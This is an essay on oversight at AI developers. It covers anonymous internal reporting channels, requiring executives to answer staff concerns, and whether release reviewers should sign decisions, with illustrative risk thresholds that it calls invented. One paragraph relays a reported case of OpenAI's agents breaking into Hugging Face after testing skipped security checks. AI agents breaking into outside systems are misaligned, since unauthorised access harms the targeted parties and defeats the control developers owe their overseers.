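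The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the report accuses. Boeing's directors had no comparable arrangement. But a quarter is too long to wait when a launch is a week away, so urgent reports should go to the directors immediately.

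A channel for raising concerns is useful only if somebody acts on them. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, staff raised the problem but no superior was required to answer them. A company could require a named executive to answer each concern in writing within a few days, and send the concern and the answer to the board if the employee remained unsatisfied.

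### Should reviewers sign their names?

Naming the person responsible for each decision could make reviewers too cautious. If a company considers a false approval 20 times as bad as a false rejection, it should refuse releases with more than a 1/21 (about 5 percent) chance of serious harm. A named reviewer who expects public disgrace after an accident, but only mild complaints after a needless refusal, might consider a false approval 100 times as bad and refuse anything above about 1 percent.

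Anonymity can instead lead reviewers to accept more risk. A reviewer whose name appears nowhere may worry less about an accident than about annoying the product team. If an accident would feel only twice as bad to that reviewer as a needless refusal, they would approve releases with up to a 33 percent chance of serious harm. They might also stop reading carefully, because nobody could trace a missed warning to them. A release with eight anonymous approvals can then appear thoroughly reviewed even if only one person studied the evidence.

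These figures are invented, and direct evidence comparing named and anonymous reviewers of AI releases is lacking. Berg's study offers some reassurance, because the bank's risk managers approved most applications even though they took the blame for defaults. But they were blamed only for ordinary financial losses, and a reviewer who could be blamed for thousands of deaths might behave differently.

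Investigators also have reasons to avoid naming people. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its leaders later said that naming culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Thompson accepts that this choice was politically understandable but argues that it had serious drawbacks, because an account that ignores individual responsibility guides future officials poorly. An internal review at an AI company might face similar pressure if its findings implicated the chief executive.

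The case for naming individuals is stronger if each person signs only for their own part. A tester can answer for whether the tests were sound, the chair of the safety group for whether its recommendation reflects the members' views, and the chief executive for accepting the remaining risk. The company should judge them on what they knew at the time and examine unnecessary refusals to release as well as accidents. It should not punish a reviewer for missing a fault that no available test could have revealed.

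The names don't all have to be public. Directors, auditors and accident investigators need them, but a junior tester who is publicly named has good reason to fear harassment after a well-known failure. The chief executive is already a public figure and can reject the advice, so the company should put that person's name on every major release decision it publishes.
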